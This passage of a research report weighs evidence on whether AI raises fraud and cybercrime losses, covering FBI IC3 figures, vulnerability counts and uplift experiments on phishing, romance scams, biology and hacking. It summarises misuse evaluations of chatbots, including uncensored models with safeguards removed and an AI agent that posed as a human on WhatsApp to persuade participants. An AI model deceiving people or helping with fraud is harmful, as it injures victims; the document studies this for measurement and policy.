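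Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* describes scammers discussing face-swapping and voice-cloning tools on Telegram, while Hughes and colleagues found that talk of deepfakes in commercial fraud on the forums they studied was mostly speculation or a reaction to the news. Dread is an English-language forum, whereas the chatbots in KT Smart Translation answer in Chinese by default. Sundriyal and colleagues also left out the marketplace channels, where people would be most likely to advertise an AI tool.

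Both datasets also end before the stronger models came out in the autumn. The Dread data stop in January 2026, just as programming with Claude was taking off on the other forums, and the CrimeBB data stop in July. AI programming went from an aid for some users to common practice in half a year, so a finding from July may already be out of date.

CrimeBB would allow a better test of whether AI helps beginners, because its data go back more than 15 years. Researchers could measure how many people who joined the forums as beginners in 2023 were selling working tools three years later, then do the same for beginners who joined in 2015, when no chatbot could have helped them. This test wouldn't depend on anyone mentioning AI in a post. The comparison would need some care, because the forums have been losing users and today's newcomers may be a different sort of person.

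## Loss trends before and after generative AI

A national loss total includes every reported fraud in which AI helped, whether or not the victim noticed the AI. Comparing totals from before and after criminals had generative AI therefore avoids the problems with labels and keywords. But we then have to estimate what the later losses would have been without AI, using earlier years or crimes where AI is less useful.

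IC3 data can be used to compare losses before and after generative AI, because IC3 published losses by type of crime long before it introduced its AI label in 2025. In the table, the figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the FBI's latest report. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, which takes them from older FBI reports. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so 2021 and 2022 are the years before generative AI.

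| Losses reported to IC3, $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 1,456 | 3,312 | 4,570 | 6,571 | 8,649 |
| Business email compromise | 2,396 | 2,742 | 2,947 | 2,770 | 3,047 |
| Confidence/romance fraud | 956 | 736 | 653 | 672 | 929 |
| Government impersonation | not listed | not listed | 394 | 406 | 798 |
| Phishing | 126 | 160 | 19 | 70 | 216 |
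| Card and cheque fraud | 173 | 264 | 174 | 200 | 283 |

### A different story for every type of fraud

Losses to investment fraud nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, as we would expect if chatbots let scammers hold more conversations. But growth slowed from 44% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, while the tools were getting better. Losses grew fastest in 2022, by 127%, before criminals had ChatGPT.

Business email compromise should be a good test of AI's effect on fraud losses, because a chatbot can write a flawless email from a fake boss. Losses rose by only 3% in two years. Perhaps AI adds little to this kind of fraud, or perhaps better defences offset its effect. In 2025, an FBI team that works with banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take in the cases it handled. Most of the team's cases in earlier years were email compromise.

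Phishing complaints fell by more than a third, from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, so AI doesn't seem to have caused a large increase in phishing. But losses from phishing rose more than elevenfold, so criminals could be sending fewer and more convincing messages. Losses rose by only 35% if we start from 2022 instead.

Losses to government impersonation barely changed in 2024 and then doubled in 2025. The average loss per complaint rose only from about $23,400 to $24,600, so nearly all of the increase came from more complaints. Cheap AI calls could produce that pattern, but only 260 of the 32,424 complaints in 2025 mention AI. Anyone attributing the increase to AI would also have to explain why voice cloning, which criminals already had in 2024, did not cause a similar increase that year.

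### Extending the earlier trend

The simplest way to estimate losses without AI is to extend the trend from before AI and treat any difference between that trend and actual losses as AI's effect. This is called an interrupted time series. It works only if the old trend would have continued without AI and nothing else that affects losses changed at the same time.

Total losses reported to IC3 were $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022. In 2025 they were $20.9 billion. The answer depends almost entirely on how we extend the first three numbers:

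| Assumed path without AI | Losses without AI in 2025 | Losses that AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Losses stay at the 2022 level | $10.3 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Losses grow by the same amount each year ($3.05 billion) | $19.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Losses grow by the same percentage each year (57%) | $39.6 billion | minus $18.7 billion |

The attributable fraction is 51%, 7% or minus 90%, depending on how losses are assumed to have changed without generative AI. The 51% figure assumes they would have stayed flat, which is hard to believe because they had been rising for years. The minus 90% figure assumes they would have kept growing by 57% a year, which is not much more plausible because no crime can grow that fast for long. The 7% figure looks sensible by comparison, but it is still a guess based on three points, two of them from pandemic years when people did much more online than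 before.

More data from before 2022 would help, and monthly figures would help more, because researchers could look for a change in the trend at a particular date. But gangs did not all start using AI in the same month. If they adopted it gradually over three years, AI would raise losses without any visible change in the trend.

### Comparing frauds or places that differ in exposure to AI

Researchers can use a comparison group to separate the effect of AI from some of the other changes over the same period. They measure the change in losses in a group that AI affects and in one that it doesn't, then subtract the second change from the first. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that losses in the two groups would have changed in parallel without AI.

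Suppose fraudsters used to steal $100 million a year in a large English-speaking country and $20 million in a country whose language they wrote badly. Chatbots then fix their grammar, and a few years later the annual losses are $130 million and $50 million. If losses in the second country would otherwise have grown by the same percentage as in the first, they would have reached $26 million, so AI added $24 million. If they would have grown by the same dollar amount, they would have reached $50 million anyway, so AI added nothing. Researchers have to choose between these assumptions, and a few years of data can seldom show which is right.

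We can try this on the IC3 figures by treating romance fraud as the exposed group, because it depends on long conversations, and card and cheque fraud as the comparison, because it depends on stolen card numbers and stolen paper. From 2022 to 2025, card and cheque losses grew by 7% and romance losses by 26%. If romance losses had also grown by 7%, they would have been $142 million lower in 2025, so AI seems to have made romance fraud worse. But from 2021 to 2025, card and cheque losses grew by 63% and romance losses fell by 3%, so by the same calculation AI seems to have reduced romance losses in 2025 by $633 million. Losses in the two groups moved in opposite directions between 2021 and 2022, so they were not on parallel paths even before ChatGPT.

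The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI. Criminals can use AI to forge a cheque or to talk a cardholder into reading out a security code. If a gang moves its staff from card fraud to romance fraud because chatbots make romance fraud easier, card losses fall and romance fraud losses rise, so the comparison counts the same move twice.

### Building a synthetic comparison

The synthetic control method compares the exposed group with a weighted mix of other groups, rather than with one group picked by hand. Researchers choose the weights so that the mix closely tracks the exposed group's losses before AI, and the gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. The method assumes that the mix would have kept tracking the exposed group without AI. It also needs comparison groups that AI doesn't affect and a pre-AI period long enough for a close match to be meaningful.

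Two years of data before ChatGPT are too few to show which mixture of other crimes best estimates romance losses without AI, because different mixtures can match those years perfectly. Romance losses fell by 23% from 2021 to 2022. A mixture of 42% identity theft and 58% non-payment and non-delivery fraud, each measured relative to its own 2021 level, fell by exactly the same percentage, as did a mixture of 89% identity theft and 11% card and cheque fraud. The first mixture puts 2025 romance losses without AI at about $1,095 million, $166 million more than the real figure, which would imply that AI lowered losses. The second puts them at about $737 million, $193 million less than the real figure, which would imply that AI raised them.

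These calculations show how easily someone with five annual figures could pick a respectable design that gives the answer they want. They are not a fair test of the methods, which can work well with long data series and clean comparison groups.

### What else changed

Cryptocurrency is the most obvious confounder. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud in 2025, $7.2 billion involved cryptocurrency. Victims can send their savings abroad in minutes, and a bank can't recall the transfer, so wider use of cryptocurrency would have raised losses even without AI. But it doesn't explain the whole increase, because while cryptocurrency investment losses grew by 25% in 2025, the FBI's figures imply that other investment losses also rose, from roughly $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion.

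The scam compounds in Southeast Asia are another confounder, since the FBI says gangs there run most cryptocurrency investment scams. If the compounds took on a fifth more workers, victims' losses could rise by a fifth without any help from AI. Estimates of the compounds' size are far too rough to rule this out. Lukosiute and colleagues assumed 370,000 to 500,000 workers worldwide and estimated what they bring in two ways. Multiplying by the monthly quotas that escaped workers describe gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year, which the researchers think is much too high. Using the ransoms and sale prices that bosses demand for workers gives $0.7 billion to $35 billion.

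Changes in how IC3 records complaints can also look like changes in crime. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while those from everyone else, including people who gave no age, fell by half. A change in how IC3 classified complaints or recorded ages is a much more likely explanation than a 17-fold rise in phishing against older people. It may also explain why phishing losses dropped from $160 million to $19 million in 2023 and then recovered. Because of that drop, phishing losses measured from 2023 show a very large increase.

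Some losses may be counted in more than one year. In 2025, IC3 received 10,516 complaints about cryptocurrency "recovery" scams, in which criminals offer to get stolen money back for a fee. Reported losses totaled $1.4 billion, but the FBI warns that this may include money lost in the original scam. The FBI removes duplicates where it can.

### Who has to pay for the loss

Tyler Moore, a security researcher at the University of Tulsa, has an explanation for rising losses that doesn't involve AI. When banks and payment companies must cover fraud losses, they spend money on prevention. Criminals therefore move to frauds where the victim bears the loss, because nobody with much money or expertise is trying to stop those frauds.

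Moore divided the IC3 categories according to who usually pays. In 2023, reported losses were $628 million where banks and other intermediaries usually pay and $11.5 billion where they usually don't. The individual categories in the second group add up to only $9.7 billion, so the printed total seems to include something else, but either figure is at least fifteen times the first group's losses. Moore also recalls Ross Anderson's older comparison of cash machine fraud in the United States and Britain. American banks had to pay for the fraud, while British banks could often make the customer pay. The technology was similar, but fraud losses per person were higher in Britain.

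Moore's own experience shows how little technology a scam of this kind needs. In April 2024, "Loretta Simmons" sent a PayPal request for $789.99. Moore's spouse, who sometimes buys things online through their shared account, texted to ask whether Moore had seen the request. Moore took the text as confirmation of a purchase and paid. PayPal closed the dispute 18 minutes after opening it because Moore had authorised the payment. Neither PayPal nor the bank refunded the money.

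Moore's explanation is plausible, but the IC3 figures support it less than they seem to. IC3 records what victims say they lost. Someone whose bank has refunded a fraudulent card payment has lost nothing and has little reason to complain, so the recorded losses would be small even if criminals had stolen a great deal from the banks. The trend also depends on the starting year. From 2022 to 2025, losses grew by 33% in the four categories where intermediaries usually pay and by 91% in the eleven where they usually don't. From 2023 to 2025, they grew by 89% and 64% respectively, the opposite of what we would expect if Moore's explanation were right.

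Liability rules still make it hard to isolate AI's effect on fraud losses. Victims usually bear the loss when a criminal has persuaded them to send the money themselves, and chatbots and cloned voices are most useful for persuasion. The frauds most exposed to AI are therefore largely the ones that banks have the least reason to prevent, so comparing types of fraud can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of liability. Comparing countries might, if one of them made its banks refund scam victims while criminals had the same AI tools everywhere.

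### Bans, releases and languages

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that gives some people access to something but not others, or gives people access at different times. National bans on chatbots look like promising examples. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, so a researcher could compare fraud there with fraud in neighbouring countries during those weeks.

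Italy's ban on ChatGPT applied to people using it in Italy, but many of the gangs that steal from Italians are elsewhere. A researcher would need to count frauds committed by criminals in Italy, while police statistics mostly count frauds by where the victims live. Criminals could also get round the ban with software that hides their location. The effect would be small, too. If ChatGPT had been adding 10% to fraud, removing it completely for four weeks would have cut the year's total by less than 1%, so the researcher would need weekly data.

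AI models have exact release dates, so a researcher could look for a jump in fraud after a new one comes out. A jump would show only what that model added to the ones criminals already had, not AI's total effect on fraud. Gangs may also need months to start using a new model.

Chatbot outages might be a better test. When a popular chatbot goes down for a few hours, criminals everywhere lose access to it, and the timing has little to do with fraud. An email security firm could check whether phishing drops during those hours. This would measure how much criminals rely on the chatbot from hour to hour, but it would miss a gang that had generated a day's messages in advance.

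Differences between languages are probably the most useful source of variation. If scammers used to write poor Finnish and decent English, chatbots improved their Finnish much more. Losses from written scams should then have grown faster in Finland than in Britain, while losses from card theft, which doesn't depend on language, should not have. Comparing against card theft would control for anything that raised all reported fraud in Finland, such as a new reporting website. However, machine translation was already improving before 2022, so the change was not sudden. Gangs may also have moved their effort from English to Finnish, in which case the study would correctly find that AI raised losses in Finland, though total losses worldwide might not have changed.

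### How large an effect we could see

To know whether an AI effect would be visible, we need an idea of how much cybercrime costs. Lukosiute and colleagues built their estimate of about $500 billion a year from three parts:

- Individuals lose about $200 billion. A 2020 survey of around 10,000 American adults by Breen and colleagues covered six types of online crime, which cost the average adult about $49 a year. The GovAI researchers adjusted this for inflation and for crimes the survey left out, then scaled it to the world by comparing national incomes.
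- Businesses and other organisations lose about $200 billion, including the cost of cleaning up. In a British government survey of 2,180 firms, 43% had suffered a breach or attack, and 16% of those reported actual harm, with the worst incident costing £8,260 on average. The researchers tripled the cost to allow for other incidents and scaled it up to the whole economy and then the world.
- Prevention costs about $100 billion. This is half of what market research firms think the world spends on cybersecurity, and the researchers assumed that the other half goes on dealing with attacks.

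Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has to be this wide because changing one input can more than double the published figure for individual losses. The six crimes in the American survey made up about 30% of complaints about cybercrime against individuals in 2019, and the researchers' calculation uses that share. Their table of inputs gives 14% for 2024, which would raise the estimate of individual losses to about $440 billion.

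They also scaled up the IC3 total directly. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of America's, which gives a global figure of $63 billion. If victims report 90% of losses, the true figure is $70 billion, and if they report 10%, it is about $630 billion. The researchers have low to moderate confidence in this method, partly because people who lose more are probably more likely to report it.

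The size of the total determines how much AI uplift it takes to reach a given amount of damage. The researchers calculated the middle column for their central estimate, and the same arithmetic gives the other two:

| Extra losses per year | Uplift needed if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
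| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

AI companies and legislators have used amounts like these to define severe harm. OpenAI's safety framework refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, while California's SB 53 uses $1 billion. California's threshold applies to a single incident, so an extra 0.2% spread over millions of frauds would not count. If AI raises only the losses and not the spending on prevention, the percentages are slightly too low. Adding $100 billion to the $400 billion of losses and clean-up costs would take a 25% increase.

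An uplift of 2% would not be visible in any of the figures in this section. Annual growth in IC3's total has ranged from 21% to 64% since 2020, so two extra percentage points in one year would not stand out. Even an uplift of 20% would be hard to see if it built up over three years, because it would add only about six points a year. A change in reporting could also produce the same increase. If victims went from reporting 10% of losses to reporting 12%, the IC3 total would rise by 20% with no change in crime.

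In a normal year, the scaled-up IC3 estimate can also change by more than the largest threshold. Reported losses rose by $4.3 billion in 2025. That implies a worldwide increase of about $160 billion if victims report 10% of losses, or $18 billion if they report 90%. At 10% reporting, AI would have to account for well over half of the increase to have added $100 billion that year.

Lukosiute and colleagues therefore propose watching several indicators instead of waiting for the total to change. Researchers would first choose a set of typical crimes, from ransomware to romance scams, and weight each by how much damage it does. For each crime, they would pick measurable signals, such as AI-written code in malware, more sophisticated attacks in security firms' data, or changes in how many workers fraud gangs need. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would regularly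 judge whether AI had raised the damage from any type of crime by a set amount, for example 20%.

The weighting would stop a dramatic but rare crime from dominating the result. AI-written code shows only that AI was involved, as the PromptLock case made clear. Staffing is a more informative signal, because a gang that takes the same money with half the workers has replaced labour, while one that takes twice as much with the same workers may have done more harm. The panel's members would still be guessing what would have happened without AI, but they could test their judgement by writing down the losses they expect for each type of crime before each year's figures come out. Members who regularly predict losses badly would deserve less trust when they estimate how much of the losses AI caused.

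### Twice as many software flaws

Counts of software flaws are a second series, and they show much larger changes. Researchers and companies publish the flaws they find in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by November 13, 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The 2025 figure comes from another tracker, CVE.ICU, which had the 2026 count slightly under 98,000. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers says that people searching for flaws with AI account for most of the surge.

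VulnCheck also says that the share of flaws that attackers actually use has stayed at about 1.4%. That is about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222, so if the share is the same in both years, attackers are using some 700 more flaws. The share would have to fall by about half to keep the number of exploited flaws the same.

In fact, it had been falling until this year. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's own analysis, compares the flaws newly known to be exploited in each half-year with all the flaws published in it. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Other organisations define an exploited flaw differently, but the number is growing in all three counts here:

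| Who counts the exploited flaws | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the six months before | 10% | 45% |
| US government's list of known exploited flaws, 2026 against a year earlier | 37% | 105% |
| Google, monthly average for January to August 2026 against 2025 | 67% | More than doubled between January and August |

The second row comes from *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), which reports an analysis by Cisco's security researchers. The third row uses figures from *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story reporting that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

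Garrity counts 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, up from about 450 in the previous six months on the same definition, which includes older flaws that attackers only recently started using. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives VulnCheck's total for 2025 as 422, but that covers only flaws published that year. Comparing it with the 495 would make the pace appear to have more than doubled.

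If the 1.4% in November uses the same definition as Garrity's, attackers have been exploiting flaws much faster since the summer. About 1,400 flaws would have been exploited by mid-November, some 900 of them in the four and a half months after June. That is about 200 a month, compared with just over 80 a month in the first half of the year. The percentage can stay steady despite such a jump because the total number of flaws is growing so fast.

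### Did AI help the attackers?

AI almost certainly caused much of the rise in published flaws, mostly through its use by people trying to fix software. The rise in exploited flaws has several possible causes. Attackers may be using AI themselves. They may also be benefiting from defenders' use of AI, because every published fix shows attackers where the old version was weak, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. Google's researchers think criminals may now be using AI to compare versions of a program before and after a fix, which would combine these two causes.

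Changes in record-keeping also affect these counts. Garrity links a large rise in recorded exploited flaws from 2024 to companies that began cataloguing many more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a popular tool for building websites. Attackers may have been exploiting those flaws for years before anyone catalogued them.

Garrity tested whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous than other flaws. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double. More importantly, the people who found these flaws reported them so that someone could fix them, so the result is weak evidence about flaws that criminals find with AI and keep to themselves.

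Up to June 2026, there was little sign that AI had made attackers quicker, even though they had far more flaws to choose from. They exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, against 196 and 194 in the corresponding counts for 2024 and 2025. This count is a fairer measure of speed than the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Some of that fall would happen even if attackers worked at the same speed, because when the number of new flaws grows quickly, a larger share of the flaws under attack are recent.

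An exploited flaw does not always lead to a loss, and one flaw can let criminals into a single company or ten thousand. Microsoft published fixes for 1,415 flaws in October 2026, of which attackers had exploited one, according to Hinton. That one could still have done more damage than all the exploited flaws in a month with fewer fixes. To estimate the losses from exploited flaws, someone would have to record which flaw let each intruder in and what the break-in cost. At-Bay's records on SonicWall devices show that an insurer can do this. If several insurers did so, they could check whether the average loss per exploited flaw had also stayed the same while the number of exploited flaws grew.

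## Uplift experiments compared with field evidence

Researchers can't rerun last year's frauds without AI, but they can stage a harmless imitation of a crime with and without it. In an uplift study of this kind, one group of participants is allowed to use AI for a task that resembles part of an offence, and a comparison group does the task without it. The researchers then compare an outcome that stands in for harm, such as clicks on a link. They usually assign participants to the groups at random. In Chainalysis's data, a large gang can put itself in the AI group by buying AI, but participants in a randomised experiment can't choose their group. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would produce, AI is probably the reason.

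Researchers set the baseline by choosing what the comparison group gets. A novice hacker without AI might have nothing, a search engine, or one of the ready-made kits that criminals sell each other. Researchers also have to compromise on the outcome they measure. They can't steal from volunteers, so fraud experiments stop before any money moves.

In some tests of criminal misuse, researchers ask a model for help with a crime and grade its answers. These tests have no participants or comparison group.

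### Grading what chatbots will say

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Each conversation had 12 fixed questions, which followed the crime from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The user admitted to a criminal purpose in half of the conversations and gave an innocent one, such as preparing a talk on security, in the other half. Another model graded 20,088 answers from 1 to 6, once for how ready the material was to use and once for how far it went beyond a web search.

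On the first scale, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. That share was 22.5% for "uncensored" models, which are open models retrained to stop refusing. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models give relatively little uplift for these crimes unless the user works hard to get round the safeguards.

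Averages over all conversations probably understate the help a criminal could get. Innocent-sounding questions drew clearly more help than openly criminal ones, and a fraudster would soon learn to ask them. He would also pick the most helpful of the 14 models. On the web-search scale, 67.5% of answers scored 1 or 2. About a third scored at least 3, meaning that the model organised the information better than someone researching by hand would.

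UK AISI's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the most useful answers almost entirely to open models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures don't fit this claim well. On the web-search scale, 10.7% of the uncensored models' answers scored 4 or more, compared with 7.5% for all models, and Mistral Medium, which is not one of the uncensored models, had the highest predicted score.

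The larger problem is that nobody measured a baseline by trying the same tasks with a search engine, so the experts who helped design the grades had to judge from experience what a search would find. The test therefore measures how much help a model gives, not how much better a fraudster does with it, which also depends on what the fraudster already knew.

### One phishing experiment, two baselines

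Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, did use people. They recruited 101 participants around universities and randomly divided them into four groups, each of which received a different kind of phishing email:

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
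| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person checking | 56% |

AI accounts for 79% of the clicks (a relative risk of about 4.7) if criminals would otherwise have sent the spam, but for none of them (a relative risk of 1) if they would otherwise have used an expert. Both calculations are correct, but quoting only the first leaves out the baseline it assumes.

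The spam was a weak baseline, because the researchers took it from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. AI and experts scored equally, but with about 25 people in each group, their true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

AI's advantage over the experts was the time it saved. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a person and write to them by hand, while the AI did it for about four cents. They estimate that a phisher who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage would make about $95 an hour more than that wage with AI, but $2 an hour less by writing expert emails. That calculation counts 30 minutes of work for every expert email, but in the experiment the whole group received the same expert email, which offered research jobs. Spreading the 30 minutes over its 24 or so recipients turns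 the expert's loss of $2 an hour into a gain of about $77. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email wouldn't work for a larger and more varied group. They are surely right, so AI's advantage depends on how many different people the criminal wants to reach.

The experiment also measured clicks, not payments. To estimate revenue, the researchers assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate taken from lawful online marketing, and that each payment is worth $136. If the rate is 0.6%, their low assumption, the estimated hourly gain from AI falls from $95 to $18. The participants had also signed up for a study and told the researchers what they worked on, so an email about a research project would have looked less odd to them than to most people.

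### A week of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* includes an experiment that tests more than whether people click, though with fewer participants. For a week, 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent, which the researchers had built to send short bursts of text, make small typing errors and go offline at night. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four).

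That is a relative risk of about 2.5, but several features of the experiment could have inflated it. Unlike real scammers, the human partners did not have months of practice or work under threat of beatings. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so part of the gap could be due to the apps. Participants also divided their time between the two partners and sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. A real victim talking only to the human might have trusted that person more.

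Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment left out the early stage at which many targets stop replying. It shows that an AI can pose as a person for a week, longer than researchers had tested before, without most people finding out. But participants' willingness to install a free app is poor evidence of how many people would have sent $50,000 to a stranger.

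### Novices in a laboratory

The most careful of these experiments is about laboratory biology, not fraud. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with the companies' safety filters turned off. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

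Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The experiment was too small to show whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, a study of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about a third of the time.

Partial progress was more informative. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any AI model did.

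AI seems to help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on questions and computer-based tasks from eight sets. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The difference between 4.16 and 1.4 matters for fraud too, because a chatbot can write to a thousand victims but can't collect cash in person.

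### A hacking trial that aged in months

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of hacking for the AI Security Institute. In the trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people of varying skill, half of them with AI, tried challenges that included three complete attacks. Almost no one in either group finished the harder attacks, and most differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for people with technical skills. Most of the novices' gain came at the start, which suggests that AI gave them some basic knowledge, or the confidence to carry on.

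Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people had to ask again at least three times. Unlike the biology trial, this trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards.

In June 2026, the same group published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although their instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking. The human participants had had eight hours. There was no new comparison group, but one was hardly necessary, because almost nobody had managed the harder attacks a few months earlier.

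The targets in those challenges didn't fight back, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, and AI may help defenders as well. Agents can also fail in other settings. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and let one person in each pair, chosen at random, use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When they ran the same AI without a person, it failed to get into any machine on the internal network. Both results can be true, since the models and the targets were different.

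In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete fairly reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the best models in December 2026 could handle tasks about ten times as long as the best models could in August 2025, when the newest models in the RAND trial came out. A small uplift in that trial is therefore weak evidence about what hackers can do now.

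### From test scores to predicted attacks

For the organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyberattack scenarios without using volunteers. They relied instead on two existing tests of AI models. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. For each scenario they first estimated their four factors, from the number of attackers to the damage per success, without AI. Then they asked estimators what each of those numbers would become if an AI could solve a puzzle of a given difficulty. A computer drew thousands of values from the estimators' ranges and multiplied them to get the expected losses.

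Nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. One of them gave a figure for the world with AI that was a third of the figure for the world without it, apparently without noticing. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five invented experts who made the estimates.

The volume of attacks is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. The models predict that the AI of late 2025 increases this volume most for phishing by amateurs and for data theft by criminals who buy stolen passwords. They predict fewer espionage attacks by the most capable states, but that prediction has the same weak basis as the predicted fall in losses.

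Neither test used for the phishing prediction measures whether a model can write a convincing email, and Murray and colleagues list the lack of social engineering tests as a limitation. The estimate therefore depends on a simulated expert's guess about what skill at hacking puzzles implies for phishing emails. Repeating a version of the Heiding experiment with each new generation of models would give a better input.

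Unlike most claims about AI and crime, though, these predictions are specific enough to test. SaferAI could publish the number of phishing emails per 1,000 mailboxes it predicts for next year, with and without AI. An email provider could then count the emails that arrived by running the same detector over stored samples from this year and next. For data theft, insurers could count claims per policy where the intruder logged in with a stolen password.

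The predictions assume that every attacker uses AI fully and gets past its safeguards, so anyone checking them against records would also have to estimate how many attackers do. If the model predicts that AI doubles phishing volume but only 30% of phishers use it, recorded volume should rise by 30%. A rise below 100% would therefore not in itself be evidence against the model.

Comparing the growth of different crimes would avoid some of this trouble. The models predict that phishing grows more than denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. If the two grew equally for several years, that would be evidence against the models, whatever the exact numbers were. The espionage prediction would be hard to check at all, because governments keep such break-ins secret and victims of successful spying don't know it happened.

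### When messages aren't the limit

An experiment on persuasion can be accurate and still forecast losses poorly, because persuasion is only one step in a scam. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* used interviews with insiders to describe a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff only found victims and won their trust. They then had to hand each victim over to senior staff, who persuaded the victim to invest. Others in the remaining 13% ran the fake investment sites and laundered the money.

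In this invented example, a gang's chat workers win the trust of 180 victims a month, and its ten senior staff can each handle 20. AI then lets the chat workers send twice as many messages, with the same success rate.

| Situation | Trusting victims | Victims the senior staff handle | Average loss | Monthly takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 180 | 180 | $20,000 | $3.6 million |
| Twice the messages | 360 | 200 | $20,000 | $4.0 million (+11%) |
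| Twice the messages, and the gang keeps the richest victims | 360 | 200 | $25,000 | $5.0 million (+39%) |
| Twice the messages and five more senior staff | 360 | 300 | $20,000 | $6.0 million (+67%) |

Doubling the messages raises losses by 11%, because the senior staff already had almost no spare time. The third row shows the realistic danger, since gangs already drop poor or sceptical targets early and would have more people to choose from. If the launderers can move only $4.5 million a month, losses in the last two rows also stop at that amount, a 25% increase.

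The same limit applies to better messages. If AI made the chat workers 2.5 times as persuasive, as in the WhatsApp experiment, the gang would have 450 trusting victims but could still handle only 200. It might instead send the same number of messages with fewer workers, and victims would then lose no more than before. According to the insiders, even that wasn't worthwhile yet, because trafficked workers cost less than AI. That could change quickly as AI prices fall.

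The most useful step to test is the one that limits what a gang can do. Aguirre and colleagues recommend this for hacking, where a small uplift at a bottleneck could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For romance scams, it would mean testing whether an AI can take over from the senior staff, a change that insiders thought too risky for the gangs to try.

### Why trials and records disagree

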